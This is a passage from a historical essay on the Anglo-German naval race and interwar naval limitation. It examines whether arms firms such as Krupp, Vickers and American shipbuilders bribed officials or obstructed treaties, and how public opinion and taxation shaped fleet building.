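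A dockyard built the ship, so no private yard got the hull contract, but the order kept the armour and gun-mounting firms working. The admirals already wanted more ships and used the contractors' needs as an argument. This was the argument that persuaded the cabinet, and it probably accounts for one of the 35 dreadnoughts Britain ordered between 1906 and 1914. It may only have brought the order forward, since the Admiralty already expected to build many more the following year.

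## Did arms firms bribe officials, sell to both sides and obstruct naval treaties?

It was ordinary business for British firms to seek approval for their drawings or try to keep rivals out, but critics accused the arms trade of much worse. In 1921 a League of Nations commission listed the usual charges: that private firms bribed officials, spread false reports about foreign armaments, bought influence over newspapers, stirred up war scares and formed international rings that played one country off against another. Several of these charges were true of particular firms at particular times. But these practices did not necessarily add ships to any navy, because a firm could use bribes to win a contract for a ship that the government was going to order anyway.

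### The armour pool and the Krupp fuses

In the 1890s armour makers in all the large naval countries wanted the same few patented processes for hardening steel. The Harvey United Steel company pooled the rights. Arming All Sides' *Vickers and Krupp* calls the company an international cartel and says its directors in 1902 came from British, American, French and German firms. It also says Krupp was earning royalties on its armour by 1896. Krupp therefore made money when other countries armoured their battleships.

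The pool's members gained whenever any large navy grew, so they shared an interest in a naval race. But the evidence shows them collecting fees, which they could do without persuading any government to order a ship. The pool also had a simpler purpose, which was to let each maker use the best process without being sued by the others.

The fuse royalties caused more outrage. In 1902 Vickers bought the right to make two Krupp fuses and agreed to pay royalties for 15 years. During the First World War, millions of the shells that British guns fired at German troops had fuses with a Krupp patent mark, and critics said that Krupp was profiting from the deaths of German soldiers.

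British law stopped all payments to Germany when the war began, so Vickers was supposed to pay the royalties to an official custodian of enemy property. According to Arming All Sides, Vickers stopped paying the custodian but went on charging the British government 1s 2d a fuse to cover the royalties. The government paid £300,329 and later deducted what it had overpaid from its final settlement with Vickers. At 1s 2d each, that sum covers about 5.1 million fuses, little more than a third of the 14.1 million that Arming All Sides estimates Vickers sold of one type alone.

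After the war Krupp claimed over £300,000, plus interest, before an Anglo-German tribunal. Krupp and Vickers settled in 1926 for £40,000, or roughly two thirds of a penny for each of the 14.1 million fuses. Krupp was therefore paid, but only after the war, and Vickers had overcharged the British taxpayer. The original fuse agreement dated from peacetime, mainly concerned army shells, and had no effect on how many ships either country built.

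### Krupp's informers in Berlin

In early November 1912 Karl Liebknecht, a Social Democratic deputy in the Reichstag, received an anonymous envelope containing 17 confidential reports on army contracts. He passed them to the war minister, Josias von Heeringen, whose brother August had run the Navy Office's News Office. The police began intercepting Krupp's post. On 7 February 1913 they arrested a Krupp employee, Maximilian Brandt, and several men from the army's administration. Investigators seized 741 similar reports from the previous three years in Essen. Liebknecht made the case public on 18 April, during the debate on the army budget. The next day he called it worse than the Panama scandal, a French bribery case of the 1890s.

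Bösch (2005), in *Krupps „Kornwalzer“*, reconstructs Brandt's methods from the court records and Krupp's own papers. Krupp had sent Brandt to Berlin in 1906, when Heinrich Ehrhardt's Düsseldorf firm was breaking into Krupp's artillery business. Brandt had once worked in the army office that handled artillery orders, and he looked up his old comrades there. He bought them beer, took them to the theatre and went to their bowling evenings. He paid ten or twenty marks for a particularly interesting piece of news, and at Christmas he gave some of the men up to 100 marks, about half a month's pay for many of them. At first the operation cost 200 to 250 marks a month (£10 to £12).

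In return Krupp learned what its competitors were charging, how their guns had performed in trials and why the army had preferred one design to another. The informants copied whole price tables, which let Krupp bid slightly lower. Brandt's reports went to Essen marked "secret", under the code name *Kornwalzer*. One defendant told the court that he had felt Krupp and the state were one and the same.

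In August 1913 a military court gave seven men sentences ranging from three weeks' arrest to six months in prison. In November a civilian court sentenced Brandt to four months, which he had already served while awaiting trial, and fined a Krupp director named Eccius 1,200 marks (£59). Krupp's chairman, Alfred Hugenberg, appeared only as a witness. The firm paid Eccius's fine and gave Brandt about 65,000 marks, on condition that he took no job it disapproved of. It also asked for the reports back so that it could burn them.

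The trials proved that Krupp's agent had bribed men in army offices for years. Krupp argued that the contracts involved came to only 0.15 per cent of its turnover and that the information he obtained had merely led it to lower its prices. The court accepted that the state had suffered no loss. Bösch objects that the state would have gained more from bids that were really secret. This is surely right, because a firm that knows its rival's price has no reason to bid much below it.

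The trials did not settle whether Krupp had bought naval secrets too. The police found some reports marked as coming from the Navy Office, but the judge cut Liebknecht short when he tried to describe Brandt's dealings there. Krupp would have had less use for such reports in the armour business, where its only German competitor was also its partner.

Brandt's informants could help Krupp take an order away from Ehrhardt, but they could not make the army buy more guns. Liebknecht also accused German arms firms of planting false stories in French newspapers to speed up rearmament, but neither trial dealt with this. The scandal did not reduce military spending, as the Reichstag passed a very large army bill that summer.

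The government also prevented much further investigation. Under pressure from the Reichstag, it appointed a commission on arms contracts, but the interior minister, Clemens von Delbrück, told officials in advance to arrange the proceedings so that abuses would not come up. After he refused to appoint Liebknecht, the Social Democrats withdrew, and the commission achieved nothing. In June 1914 a new law increased the penalties for betraying military secrets.

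### The Japanese navy scandal of 1914

In January 1914 Liebknecht defended a man who had blackmailed his former employer, the German electrical firm Siemens-Schuckert, with letters about bribes to senior Japanese officers and officials. Bösch records that the court gave the man two years in prison and would not let anyone read out the letters. *Vorwärts*, the Social Democrats' newspaper, printed them in June.

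News of the trial reached Tokyo at once, and the investigation there soon spread to Vickers. Vickers' agent, the trading company Mitsui, had paid a large sum to Vice-Admiral Matsumoto Kazu in connection with the battlecruiser *Kongō*, which Japan had ordered from Vickers in 1910. A Japanese court martial sent Matsumoto to prison.

This bribe did concern a major warship, but Japan would almost certainly have bought the ship without it. The navy wanted a modern battlecruiser from a British yard so that Japanese yards could build others to the same design. Armstrong was the main alternative to Vickers, so the bribe can at most have decided which British firm won the contract.

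The exposure of the bribe had a far greater effect on the fleet, because it delayed a naval programme. Crowds protested in Tokyo, and parliament's upper house cut the navy's request for new ships much more deeply than the lower house had. The two houses could not agree on a budget, and in March the government of Yamamoto Gonnohyōe, himself an admiral, resigned.

### Churchill's naval holiday

In March 1912 Churchill suggested to the Commons that Britain and Germany both start no new battleships for a year. He expected Germany to start three in 1913 and Britain to start five in reply, so a "holiday" would mean eight fewer ships. He repeated the idea in March 1913. That October he offered to delay four British ships for twelve months if Germany delayed two.

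By Tirpitz's own ratio of two capital ships to three, it was a good bargain for Germany to give up three ships if Britain gave up five. But the Germans objected that a pause would breach the naval law, that the postponed ships would all fall due together afterwards, that France and Russia would go on building in the meantime, and that the yards would have to discharge skilled men. Many Germans suspected a trick by a rival that was finding the race expensive, and the Conservative press in Britain was scornful too.

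Idle yards were a real problem, but they were also a convenient argument for a minister who simply wanted the battleships and could cite concern for workers instead. Tirpitz opposed any pause, so the yards had no need to obstruct the naval holiday. In 1913–14 Germany ordered three dreadnoughts and Britain five, as Churchill had predicted.

### The Washington treaty

After the war, the arms firms faced a much greater threat to their business. In February 1922 Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty at Washington that limited the total tonnage of their battleships and, with a few exceptions, stopped them from starting new ones for ten years. The Admiralty cancelled four enormous battlecruisers that it had ordered only months before from private yards, including Beardmore, John Brown and Fairfield. American yards lost battleships and battlecruisers that they had already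 begun.

The *Report of the Special Committee on Investigation of the Munitions Industry* (1936), by the US Senate's Nye Committee, says that the naval part of the conference "succeeded in stopping a naval race". The committee admitted that its record of what arms companies had done about the conference was incomplete, and most of what it had found concerned chemical firms and poison gas. Shipbuilders may therefore have lobbied hard but unsuccessfully against the treaty and left little trace.

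Established British firms failed in significant numbers in the 1920s and 1930s, as Miller (2015) notes in *Planning and Profits*. Armstrong had to merge its arms business with Vickers in 1927, and the Coventry Ordnance Works closed. The shipyards could not make the government order battleships, but the warship builders outside a small circle of government advisers formed a ring and fixed prices, which let them charge the government more for the ships it did order. By 1932 they had code names. Miller describes the ring as one of the most sophisticated profiteering groups of its day, and the Admiralty did not close it down until 1941.

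The firms may have had more power before 1914 than they had over the Washington treaty. By 1922 the German fleet was gone, governments were deep in debt and voters were tired of war. The treaty also put no limit on the number of cruisers, so the yards could still hope for cruiser orders. Even so, they faced many lean years. In a history he wrote during the Second World War, Senator Walsh of Massachusetts called 1922 to 1930 the American navy's "period of decline".

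In the end, the Japanese government brought down the treaty system. Its delegates walked out of the London naval talks on 15 January 1936, and the U.S. Naval Institute notes that the government had signalled for months that it would no longer accept the limits.

### William Shearer at Geneva

In the summer of 1927, Britain, the United States and Japan met at Geneva to try to limit cruisers. Three American companies, Bethlehem, Newport News and the owners of New York Shipbuilding, had just received cruiser orders worth $53.7 million, which an agreement would probably have cut. They paid a publicist, William Shearer, to attend. Time's *Lobbyist Shearer* describes how he spent six weeks spreading statistics meant to keep the British and American positions apart. He took credit for the conference's failure.

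The public found out in 1929 because Shearer sued the companies for $257,655 in back pay. Time's *Arson* reports his claim that he had spent a six-figure sum to "break up" the conference, and that the companies had so far paid him $25,000. According to a cable printed as *Big Navies*, the president of New York Shipbuilding told a Senate committee that the three firms had paid Shearer about $46,750 in all. *Big Navy Propaganda* records that Charles Schwab, the chairman of Bethlehem, called the arrangement most unwise and said he had heard of it only many months later. Viscount Bridgeman, First Lord of the Admiralty at the time, had said that Britain did not dispute the American claim to an equal navy. In a letter to *The Times*, summarised in *Against Britain*, he complained that this statement had been deliberately misrepresented to stir up ill feeling.

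Shearer certainly worked for the companies and wanted the talks to fail. The evidence that he made them fail comes from him, and he changed his story. His lawsuit depended on his having wrecked the conference, but he told the senators that he did not claim to have broken it up and that no American delegate had wanted it to fail (*Naval Propagandist*). The Nye Committee's *Report on Government Manufacture of Munitions* (1936) notes his boast that eight large cruisers were under construction because of him, but Congress had authorised eight cruisers in 1924.

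The two governments disagreed seriously regardless of what he did. Britain wanted many small cruisers to protect its trade routes, while the United States, with few overseas bases, wanted fewer, larger ones with heavier guns. That disagreement is enough to explain the failure at Geneva. The governments compromised in London three years later.

The American navy's part in the affair was almost as awkward as the shipbuilders'. Shearer testified that Admiral Pratt had urged him to go to Geneva, and the navy did not deny to the Nye Committee that Shearer had held confidential documents in Geneva. Some officers evidently found the shipbuilders' agent useful. Shearer also claimed that Secretary of State Kellogg got him dismissed by threatening Bethlehem with a $15 million lawsuit, according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Naval Armaments* (1929). Shearer is a poor witness, but if his claim is true,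 the government could discipline its contractors when it wanted to.

Shearer went on to lobby for a bill to build fifteen more cruisers. *American Shipbuilders* reports that after it passed in 1929, he wrote to the president of Newport News that a secret British document he had obtained had influenced the bill's course in the Senate. He was again writing to a man whose company had paid him. The bill's programme was also far smaller than the one before Congress after Geneva, which called for 71 ships costing $740 million.

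### The Senate munitions inquiry

The Senate set up a much larger inquiry in 1934 under Gerald Nye of North Dakota. It held 93 hearings and questioned more than 200 witnesses, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. The committee found that "almost without exception" the American arms companies it investigated had at times resorted to what amounted to bribing foreign officials or their friends. It found many cases of arms companies opposing proposals to limit armaments, and no case of a company supporting one.

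The committee also examined naval contracts at home. The yards had made profits of 25 to 37 per cent on the 1927 cruisers. Each of the three biggest shipbuilders bid in a way that left the others their share, and the committee remarked that if the firms had not talked about their bids, "there was telepathy". In 1934 Congress limited profits on warships to 10 per cent of the price, but the committee thought this limit unenforceable. The navy knew nothing about the yards' costs, and the shipbuilders were already meeting to agree on how to count their overheads.

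The committee was more cautious about the gravest charge, that arms firms caused wars. It said its evidence did not show that wars had started "solely because of the activities of munitions makers". The word "solely" left open the possibility that the firms may have helped cause wars, but the committee had looked for stronger evidence for well over a year without finding it.

The senators agreed on the findings but disagreed on the remedy. Four of the seven, including Nye, wanted the government to own enough shipyards and factories to build all its warships and make their armour, gun forgings and shells. They estimated that enlarging the navy yards could cost as little as $23.6 million. The other three preferred strict regulation. They argued that towns with large state arms plants would press politicians to keep the plants at full production whether or not the country needed the weapons.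 This is a good objection, because private ownership is only one reason people want a shipyard kept busy.

In 1935 Congress passed a neutrality law that created a board to license arms exports and banned sales to countries at war, but it did not nationalise the industry. The Senate cut off the committee's funding early in 1936 after Nye attacked the late president Woodrow Wilson, according to the Senate's website, as quoted in the encyclopedia article *Nye Committee*.

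### The British Royal Commission

British opinion was at least as hostile. In the Peace Ballot of 1934–35, an unofficial national poll that Miller describes, more than ten million people supported abolishing private profit from arms sales. The government appointed a royal commission under Sir John Bankes in February 1935, according to The National Archives' *Royal Commission on the Private Manufacture of and Trading in Arms*. The commission held 22 public sessions, whose subjects included the old Mulliner affair. Arming All Sides' *The Arms Trade on Trial* (2014) suggests that Britain has never come closer to banning private arms sales.

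The commission reported in the autumn of 1936 and called for much more state control. The Spectator's *The State and the Arms Industry* (1936) welcomed the fact that the recommendations were unanimous. But the commission advised against a state monopoly, as Sir Thomas Inskip, the minister for the co-ordination of defence, reminded the Commons within days when a member asked him to take over the industry (Hansard (1936)). An advance account in Papers Past says that the commission also wanted the state to take full control of arms production and conscript capital as soon as a war broke out.

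In May 1937 the government published its reply to the report, and a New Zealand newspaper covered it under the headline *Partial Acceptance*. Ministers agreed with the report's main conclusion, that there should be no state monopoly, which required them to do nothing. By then Britain was rearming and needed all the capacity the private firms had. When a member asked the following year what ministers had done about one of the other recommendations, a Treasury minister only referred him to paragraph 24 of the reply (Hansard's *Private Trading in Arms*). Arming All Sides says that the government buried the report, which is a little strong, since ministers accepted its main conclusion openly.

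The commission found no great abuse in private manufacture, but the warship builders' ring was fixing prices during the inquiry. The finding is therefore a poor guide to what the navy was paying. It deserves more weight on whether arms firms had controlled British policy, because critics had every chance to argue that in public.

### Contracts and national policy

Miller points out that the two most popular theories about arms firms are hard to reconcile. In one, "merchants of death" play countries off against each other and sell to both sides, while in the other, the firms are too close to their own government. Krupp and Vickers at times did a little of each. In the proven cases of bribery, the money went to people who handled contracts, such as army clerks in Berlin and an admiral in Tokyo. Bösch finds no minister, deputy or journalist among those Krupp bribed. Ministers and members of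 parliament decided how many ships Germany or Britain would build, and a firm that wanted to change their minds needed arguments, allies or votes.

This separation was weakest in countries that bought their warships abroad. The Nye Committee describes how Chile acquired a considerable fleet soon after the First World War, which alarmed Argentina, Brazil and Peru. The committee names Vickers as the seller, probably wrongly, since the main ship was an Armstrong battleship that Chile bought back from the British government in 1920. Vickers then led sales to Chile and Argentina, while the American firm Electric Boat led sales to Peru and Brazil. The president of Electric Boat admitted that the arms Peru could afford would not bring victory and might bring war closer, but the company sold them anyway. In a small navy with no shipyards or design staff of its own, the same few officials might decide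 whether to buy and from whom, so a bribe could easily affect both decisions.

The committee also thought that American shipbuilders had influenced policy at home. In 1932, while a $617 million naval bill was before Congress, the president of the Bath Iron Works in Maine got a newspaper publisher to reprint a discredited story about Japanese war plans. Members of Congress from Maine then took up the cause. A year later the navy received $238 million for ships from a public works fund, which the committee called the shipbuilders' "most recent demonstration of power".

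The case for the yards' influence is better here than in most of the European examples, but the plan had other powerful supporters. Navy officials had asked the trade unions to support it, the unions hoped for jobs, and President Roosevelt, a former assistant secretary of the navy, wanted a bigger fleet himself. The yards' own power is much easier to see in the prices they charged afterwards. They frankly told the committee that they had raised them because the navy needed so many ships at once.

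## Did the public want the ships, and would it pay for them?

British and German ministers could keep ordering battleships only as long as voters and taxpayers tolerated it. Navalists treated the huge crowds that came to see the ships as proof of popular support, but people could enjoy the spectacle without wanting a larger fleet. Many who did want one expected somebody else to pay for it.

### Launches and fleet reviews

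Reporters from around the world watched Edward VII launch the *Dreadnought* in 1906, according to the BBC's *How the Dreadnought sparked the 20th Century's first arms race*. Rüger (2009), in *The Great Naval Game*, finds that launches and fleet reviews in Britain and Germany had become more frequent, elaborate and expensive than at any time since the late eighteenth century. They were both royal ceremonies and public entertainment, and regularly drew hundreds of thousands of people. When the British fleet visited the Thames in July 1909, a million spectators reportedly watched in London. At Southend, police repeatedly closed the pier because some 20,000 people were trying to get onto it. A tailor and the makers of Oxo, a beef extract, used the *Dreadnought* in their advertising.

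Some historians, including Hans-Ulrich Wehler, have explained German national festivals as a way of manipulating the masses. Rüger agrees that the British and German governments both tried to use naval ceremonies to promote their fleets. But newspapers, film companies, businesses such as the makers of Oxo, and the public also shaped these events, often in ways that officials could not control.

The British and German navies both used ship names to attract regional loyalty. Britannia's Dragon's *The 'Welshness' of HMS Carnarvon* describes the cruiser, launched on the Clyde in 1903, as one of the first British warships with a name from the "Celtic fringe". Many of her crew spoke Welsh to each other. The German government had more to gain from regional names, because the army still had strong regional traditions while the navy belonged to the whole empire. Germany named its first eight dreadnought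 battleships after parts of the country: *Nassau*, *Westfalen*, *Rheinland*, *Posen*, *Ostfriesland*, *Helgoland*, *Thüringen* and *Oldenburg*.

The organisers also had foreign spectators in mind, and Rüger treats the British and German ceremonies as responses to each other. When Edward VII visited Kiel in June 1904, Wilhelm II, who loved display, insisted on showing him nearly the whole German fleet, although Bülow and Tirpitz would have preferred to show less of it to avoid alarming the British. The shows continued after 1909, when in Rüger's view Britain had effectively won the race, so their popularity did not depend on the race being close.

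### How prestige could keep a programme going

A country's rank at sea depended partly on what other people thought of its fleet. A minister could drop a ship fairly easily while it was only in a draft budget. Once he had announced it, people at home and abroad might take its cancellation as a sign that the country was short of money or resolve. He would be blamed immediately, while each taxpayer would save very little. He might therefore keep a ship that his admirals could do without. Bönker similarly writes that political parties came to regard a first-rate navy as a mark of a strong nation, whatever the exact ratio of ships.

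In December 1908 Bülow proposed that Germany build three large ships a year from 1909 to 1914 and then two a year until 1917, instead of four a year until 1911 and two a year after that. Both schedules came to 24 ships, but Bülow's would have delayed three of them by three years each. Tirpitz still rejected the plan as a "humiliation", according to Sondhaus in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910*. In June 1909 Admiral Müller, who ran the Kaiser's naval cabinet, defended the law of 1908 as a matter of national honour.

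This is fairly good evidence that prestige made cuts harder, but Tirpitz had another motive. Sondhaus notes that he was secretly planning a new bill to fill the gap after 1911. Bülow's schedule would have removed half of that gap in advance, so talk of humiliation was useful to Tirpitz whether or not he felt humiliated.

Governments could sometimes cut shipbuilding despite the prestige attached to it. Britain reduced its annual programme from four large ships in 1905–06 to two in 1908–09. The Conservative press complained, but Britain was so far ahead that the government could argue the country had lost nothing. Countries could also avoid a loss of rank by cutting together, as they did in the Washington treaty.

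### What crowds, newspapers and elections can show

Attendance is the weakest measure of support for more ships, because the crowds came to see ships the navy already owned. If the report from the Thames is even roughly correct, about ten times as many people turned out in London as belonged to the British Navy League across the whole empire in 1914. Heeringen admitted in 1900 that the News Office had not won over the German masses, and the British league had similar doubts about working men.

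Newspaper sales are not much better evidence of what the public wanted. In 1906 the *Daily Mail* serialised a novel about a German invasion, and its owner, Lord Northcliffe, had the author send the invaders through towns where the paper hoped to find readers. People may have bought the paper for the story without wanting more battleships. In December 1909, just before a general election, the *Daily Mail* ran a series by Robert Blatchford, a former socialist, who said that Germany was deliberately preparing to destroy the British Empire. Sondhaus finds that the articles failed to start a new scare.

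The large Conservative majority at the Croydon by-election in March 1909 frightened Liberal MPs, but their party had been losing by-elections for some time. Murray (2009), in *The 'People's Budget' A Century On*, connects these defeats with the recession that began in 1907, when rising unemployment made tariffs on foreign goods more popular. In July 1907 Labour won a by-election in Jarrow, a town that depended on the Palmers shipyard, although Labour MPs generally opposed higher naval spending. Four candidates stood, so it is hard to say what the result meant for the navy.

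In the general election of January 1910, nearly every candidate of the Unionists (the Conservatives and their allies) tried to use the navy as an issue. The Unionists gained 105 seats and finished with 273 to the Liberals' 275. If voters were punishing the government for neglecting the fleet, the swing should have been largest where people built ships. It was nearly 20 per cent in Portsmouth, but Sondhaus finds that swings in the five other main dreadnought-building centres were closer to the national average. Portsmouth also had an unusual candidate, Lord Charles Beresford, the best-known admiral in the country.

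Supporting the navy did not protect Liberal MPs, either. *Peace and Retrenchment* (Johnson, 2017) counts 36 Liberals among the 114 MPs affiliated to the Navy League in 1908. Their numbers fell in 1910 because many sat for marginal constituencies that the Unionists won back. The main election issues were the budget, tariffs and the House of Lords. Both large parties had accepted the eight dreadnoughts of 1909, so people who wanted only four could vote for that only where Labour had put up a candidate. The result therefore shows that building eight ships was politically safe, but not that most people had wanted eight.

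The German elections are even harder to interpret. In January 1907 the Social Democrats, who opposed the fleet, won only 43 seats, down from 81 in 1903. But the Kaiser had called the election over a colonial war, and the party received more votes than before. It lost seats largely because its opponents supported each other in the second round of voting. In January 1912 it won 110 seats with more than a third of the vote, which made it the largest party in the Reichstag. Voters were angry about food prices and the taxes of 1909. Treating the party's losses in 1907 as support for the fleet would mean treating its gains in 1912 as opposition, yet the new Reichstag passed Tirpitz's third amendment within months.

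### Who paid in Britain

In the spring of 1909 Lloyd George had to cover a deficit of about £16 million, more than any British government had faced in peacetime. According to Murray, old-age pensions accounted for £8.75 million of this and new warships for nearly £3 million. The warships' share was small partly because most of the cost of the four contingent dreadnoughts would fall in the following year.

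Lloyd George, the Chancellor, had begun planning a wide range of new taxes before the cabinet quarrelled over the dreadnoughts. In November 1908 Charles Hobhouse, a Treasury minister, noted in his diary that Lloyd George was encouraging other ministers to spend so that he could justify asking for more money. Lloyd George wanted to pay for several years of social reform and prove that Britain could do it without tariffs. The Unionists argued that Britain could no longer raise enough revenue under free trade. Higher naval spending strengthened their case for tariffs, so they had a fiscal as well as a naval reason to want a big shipbuilding programme.

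The budget of 29 April 1909 raised the general rate of income tax from 1s to 1s 2d in the pound. People with more than £5,000 a year also paid a "supertax" of 6d in the pound on everything above £3,000. A man with £6,000 a year therefore paid £50 more in ordinary income tax and £75 in supertax, together about 2 per cent of his income. Lloyd George also raised death duties and pub licence fees, and introduced taxes on land values. But about 750,000 of the million income-tax payers paid no more income tax than before, and some of those with children paid less. Working people, who mostly earned too little to pay income tax, paid through higher duties on tobacco and spirits. Sondhaus estimates that the richest tenth of the population would pay three quarters of the increase.

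The budget did not test whether ordinary voters would make sacrifices for the fleet, because Lloyd George deliberately asked little of them. The people it taxed most heavily objected loudly. In a speech at Limehouse in London on 30 July, Lloyd George described workmen dropping their coppers into the hat for the dreadnoughts. "We went round Belgravia," he said of one of the richest parts of London, "and there has been such a howl ever since". This was a little unfair, because Unionists were willing to have the country pay for ships but preferred tariffs, which would have spread the cost over everybody who bought imported food and goods. Lloyd George also passed over the fact that much of the new money was for pensions.

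On 30 November the House of Lords rejected the budget by 350 votes to 75, which forced the January election. The Liberals lost their majority and needed the 82 Irish Nationalists to pass the budget. The Irish disliked the higher whiskey duty, but they wanted to end the Lords' power to block self-government for Ireland, and Asquith had now promised to act on that. The budget became law on 29 April 1910, partly because of this bargain over Ireland, which was unrelated to battleships.

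The new taxes worked very well, except for those on land values, which cost more to collect than they brought in. Murray finds that Britain needed no more new taxes until 1914. According to Johnson, yearly naval spending rose from £31.4 million in 1906 to £48.8 million in 1913, which accounted for almost all of the increase in the defence budget. Once a fairly small number of rich people were paying more, the government could enlarge the fleet without asking voters again.

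### Who paid in Germany

Bülow faced much the same problem with fewer ways to solve it. The states controlled income and property taxes, so the imperial government depended mainly on customs duties and taxes on consumption. It had also borrowed heavily for the army, the colonies and the fleet. Bülow now wanted about £25 million a year in new revenue. Most of it was to come from taxes on ordinary consumers, but he also asked for an inheritance tax on property that wealthy families passed to their children.

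Bülow's majority, the Bülow Bloc, was formed after the 1907 election and combined Conservatives with liberals. The liberals wanted property owners to contribute, but the Conservatives, many of them landowners, did not want a Reichstag elected by all adult men to gain power over family estates. On 23 March 1909 a Reichstag committee rejected the death duties, a state monopoly on spirits and taxes on gas, electricity and newspaper advertisements. Dominion's *German Finances* (1909) reported, under the subheading "The Navy Budget", that this left Bülow with only £5 million. Two days later, according to a Press Association cable, the National Liberals were refusing to co-operate with the Conservatives.

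The Conservatives then joined the Catholic Centre, which Bülow had campaigned against in 1907. The two parties rushed £19.35 million in new or higher indirect taxes through committee over the protests of the liberals and socialists, the Press Association's *German Politics* reported. The taxed items included beer, tobacco, spirits, matches and railway tickets. The two parties also wanted to raise several million pounds from taxes on shares and land sales, which would fall more on townspeople than on landed families who kept their estates.

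In late June the full Reichstag rejected the inheritance tax by eight votes. The Social Democrats had supported Bülow on it, according to the Bush Advocate's *German Taxation* (1909), although they opposed the fleet it would help pay for. Bülow resigned in July after the Reichstag passed the other taxes. His successor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, told the deputies that the need for sound finances outweighed the defects of what they had agreed.

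The crisis broke the governing coalition and made further increases much harder, but it removed no ships from the programme. The naval law still required four large ships a year, and construction spending kept rising until 1911–12. Ferguson (1994), in *Public Finance and National Security*, argues that the Prussian Conservatives and the defenders of the states' rights limited the empire's revenue and therefore its armaments. In December 1912 the Kaiser said that Germans were "prepared to make any sacrifice" for military purposes. Ferguson thinks he was wrong, and that the groups most often associated with German militarism were the hardest to persuade. Ferguson's argument that Germany could have afforded more is plausible, but it assumes that the parties might have agreed on who should pay.

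### The opponents of the fleet

The Radicals on the left of the British Liberal Party wanted to spend the money on social reform instead of ships. They also thought a self-serving class of officials, rich men and arms manufacturers had too much influence over policy. A parliamentary committee for reducing armaments soon claimed more than 100 MPs. But when one of its allies moved a resolution for cuts in March 1908, only 57 Liberals voted for it. A year later 36 Liberals joined Labour in voting against the higher naval estimates, which passed by 322 votes to 83. In March 1910 the next estimates passed a half-empty House by 225 to 34.

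Liberals had several reasons to give way. Johnson points out that a navy could not be used to oppress people at home, did not require conscription and protected the sea trade on which free trade depended. Few MPs felt able to contradict the admirals. One Liberal, Alfred King, said that even colleagues who worried about the cost would usually accept "anything advised by the Admiralty" if the party's leaders approved.

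Some MPs also represented constituencies with shipyards. McKenna estimated that one dreadnought kept about 7,000 men fully employed for two years. In September 1908 Winston Churchill asked McKenna for Admiralty work to relieve unemployment on the Clyde and the Tyne, but a few months later he told the cabinet that four dreadnoughts were enough. The budget removed another objection. In March 1909 the Liberal MP Leo Chiozza Money advised his economising colleagues to put less effort into cutting armaments and more into making "the right people pay" for them.

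The Radicals had been more successful before 1909. In 1905 Lord Cawdor, the outgoing Conservative First Lord, had recommended ordering four large armoured ships a year. Under pressure from its own backbenchers, the Liberal government ordered three, three and two over the next three years, four fewer than he had recommended. It then ordered eight in 1909–10, which brought the four-year total to 16, the number Cawdor had wanted. The Radicals had only postponed four ships, and the sudden catching-up probably alarmed people more than a steady programme would have.

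J. A. Hobson, an economist and journalist, offered a broader explanation in *Imperialism* (1902). He argued that wages in rich countries were too low for workers to buy everything that industry could produce, so the owners of surplus capital looked for investments abroad and wanted armed protection for them. In his view, investors and arms makers gained at the expense of the country as a whole. He proposed redistributing income so that people could buy more at home. His theory fits Graham's appeal for Beardmore's underused yard at Dalmuir fairly well, but it cannot easily explain why shopkeepers and teachers who owned no foreign shares joined navy leagues.

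Norman Angell, who managed the Paris edition of the *Daily Mail*, addressed those people directly. In *The Great Illusion* (1910) he argued that a modern country could not enrich itself by conquest. Its wealth depended on credit and trade, so a German army that looted London would ruin German banks and customers as well. Nor could a large fleet win Germany more trade, because merchants bought from whoever offered the best terms. The book sold very widely, but it was of little use against the naval estimates. An admiral could agree with all of it and still ask for six dreadnoughts, because Angell did not say that war was impossible and accepted that Britain needed defences as long as other governments still believed in conquest.

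In the first days of August 1914, Hobson helped organise a committee for British neutrality, and Angell's Neutrality League gave out hundreds of thousands of leaflets. According to Johnson, they failed largely because the crisis moved so quickly.

The German Social Democrats had far more supporters than the British Radicals, and opposed the fleet much more consistently. They said it served capitalists and provoked Britain, and that workers paid for it through the price of food, beer and tobacco. In July 1909 they warned that Germany was heading for financial collapse, according to a second report printed as the Press Association's *German Politics*. But the chancellor answered to the Kaiser, not to a Reichstag majority, and the other large parties would not join the Social Democrats in cutting the fleet, so even with 110 of the 397 deputies they could only vote against it.

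### Why Germany turned back to the army

The army had always been the larger German service. In 1904 it cost £36.6 million, against £10.7 million for the navy, according to 1914-1918-Online's *arms race prior to 1914 armament policy*. Russia's defeat by Japan the following year made an attack from the east unlikely for some time, and the army asked for fairly little, which left more room in the budget for Tirpitz's navy.

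By 1912 Russia was rebuilding its army, and the Moroccan crisis of 1911 had brought Germany close to war with France as well as Britain. Bönker describes a growing number of critics, inside and outside the government, who said that Germany could not outspend Britain at sea and should return to strengthening its position on land. Bethmann agreed with much of this, and during the winter of 1911–12 he encouraged the army to make its own budget request, partly to hold down the navy's. Tirpitz had wanted six additional large ships and got three. According to Weir, the Reichstag began putting the army first in its budgets again in 1912.

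The Balkan Wars began in October 1912. They greatly weakened Turkey, which Germany had hoped to have on its side, and made Serbia a stronger enemy of Austria, Germany's main ally. In the summer of 1913 the Reichstag enlarged the peacetime army by about 136,000 men. To pay for this it imposed a one-time levy of about a billion marks (£49 million) on property and high incomes, and a lasting tax on increases in wealth. The Social Democrats voted against the increase in soldiers but for the taxes, while the Conservatives opposed the lasting tax. The majority missing in 1909 now existed, and it raised the money for the army. This weakens Ferguson's case a little, since the limit on revenue could rise when enough deputies felt threatened.

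The navy lost out to the army, although Keim's new Army League had roughly 90,000 individual members, little more than a quarter of the Navy League's total. Many of the shipyards were desperate for orders, and Tirpitz was still in office. But the generals could now point to a danger that most parties believed in, while the extra battleships of the previous decade had only led Britain to build more. Krupp also made guns for the army, so it had little reason to resist the shift. The naval law still provided two or three large ships a year without the need for a campaign, but the Navy League and the yards could not get the rate back to four.

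## Was the German fleet built to protect the social order at home?

Eckart Kehr, a young Berlin historian, published one of the most influential explanations of the German fleet in 1930. Most German historians of his day thought that a country's position abroad shaped its policies at home, but Kehr argued the reverse. As Weir summarises him, he concluded that financial and political interests inside Germany had produced the fleet, rather than the need to respond to foreign pressure. Kehr treated Prussian landowners as partners in building the fleet, although in 1909 they helped to defeat an inheritance tax that would have paid for battleships.

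Few German historians accepted Kehr's argument at first. Hans-Ulrich Wehler republished Kehr's essays in 1965, and in the early 1970s he and Volker Berghahn developed the argument, claiming that Germany's rulers wanted the fleet to stabilise the monarchy and free it from the Reichstag. The subtitle of Berghahn's 1971 book on Tirpitz calls the naval programme a strategy for a domestic crisis.

### The argument in six steps

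*Social Imperialism and Wilhelmine Germany* (1979) summarises most of the reasoning. With Berghahn's point about the Reichstag added, it runs as follows:

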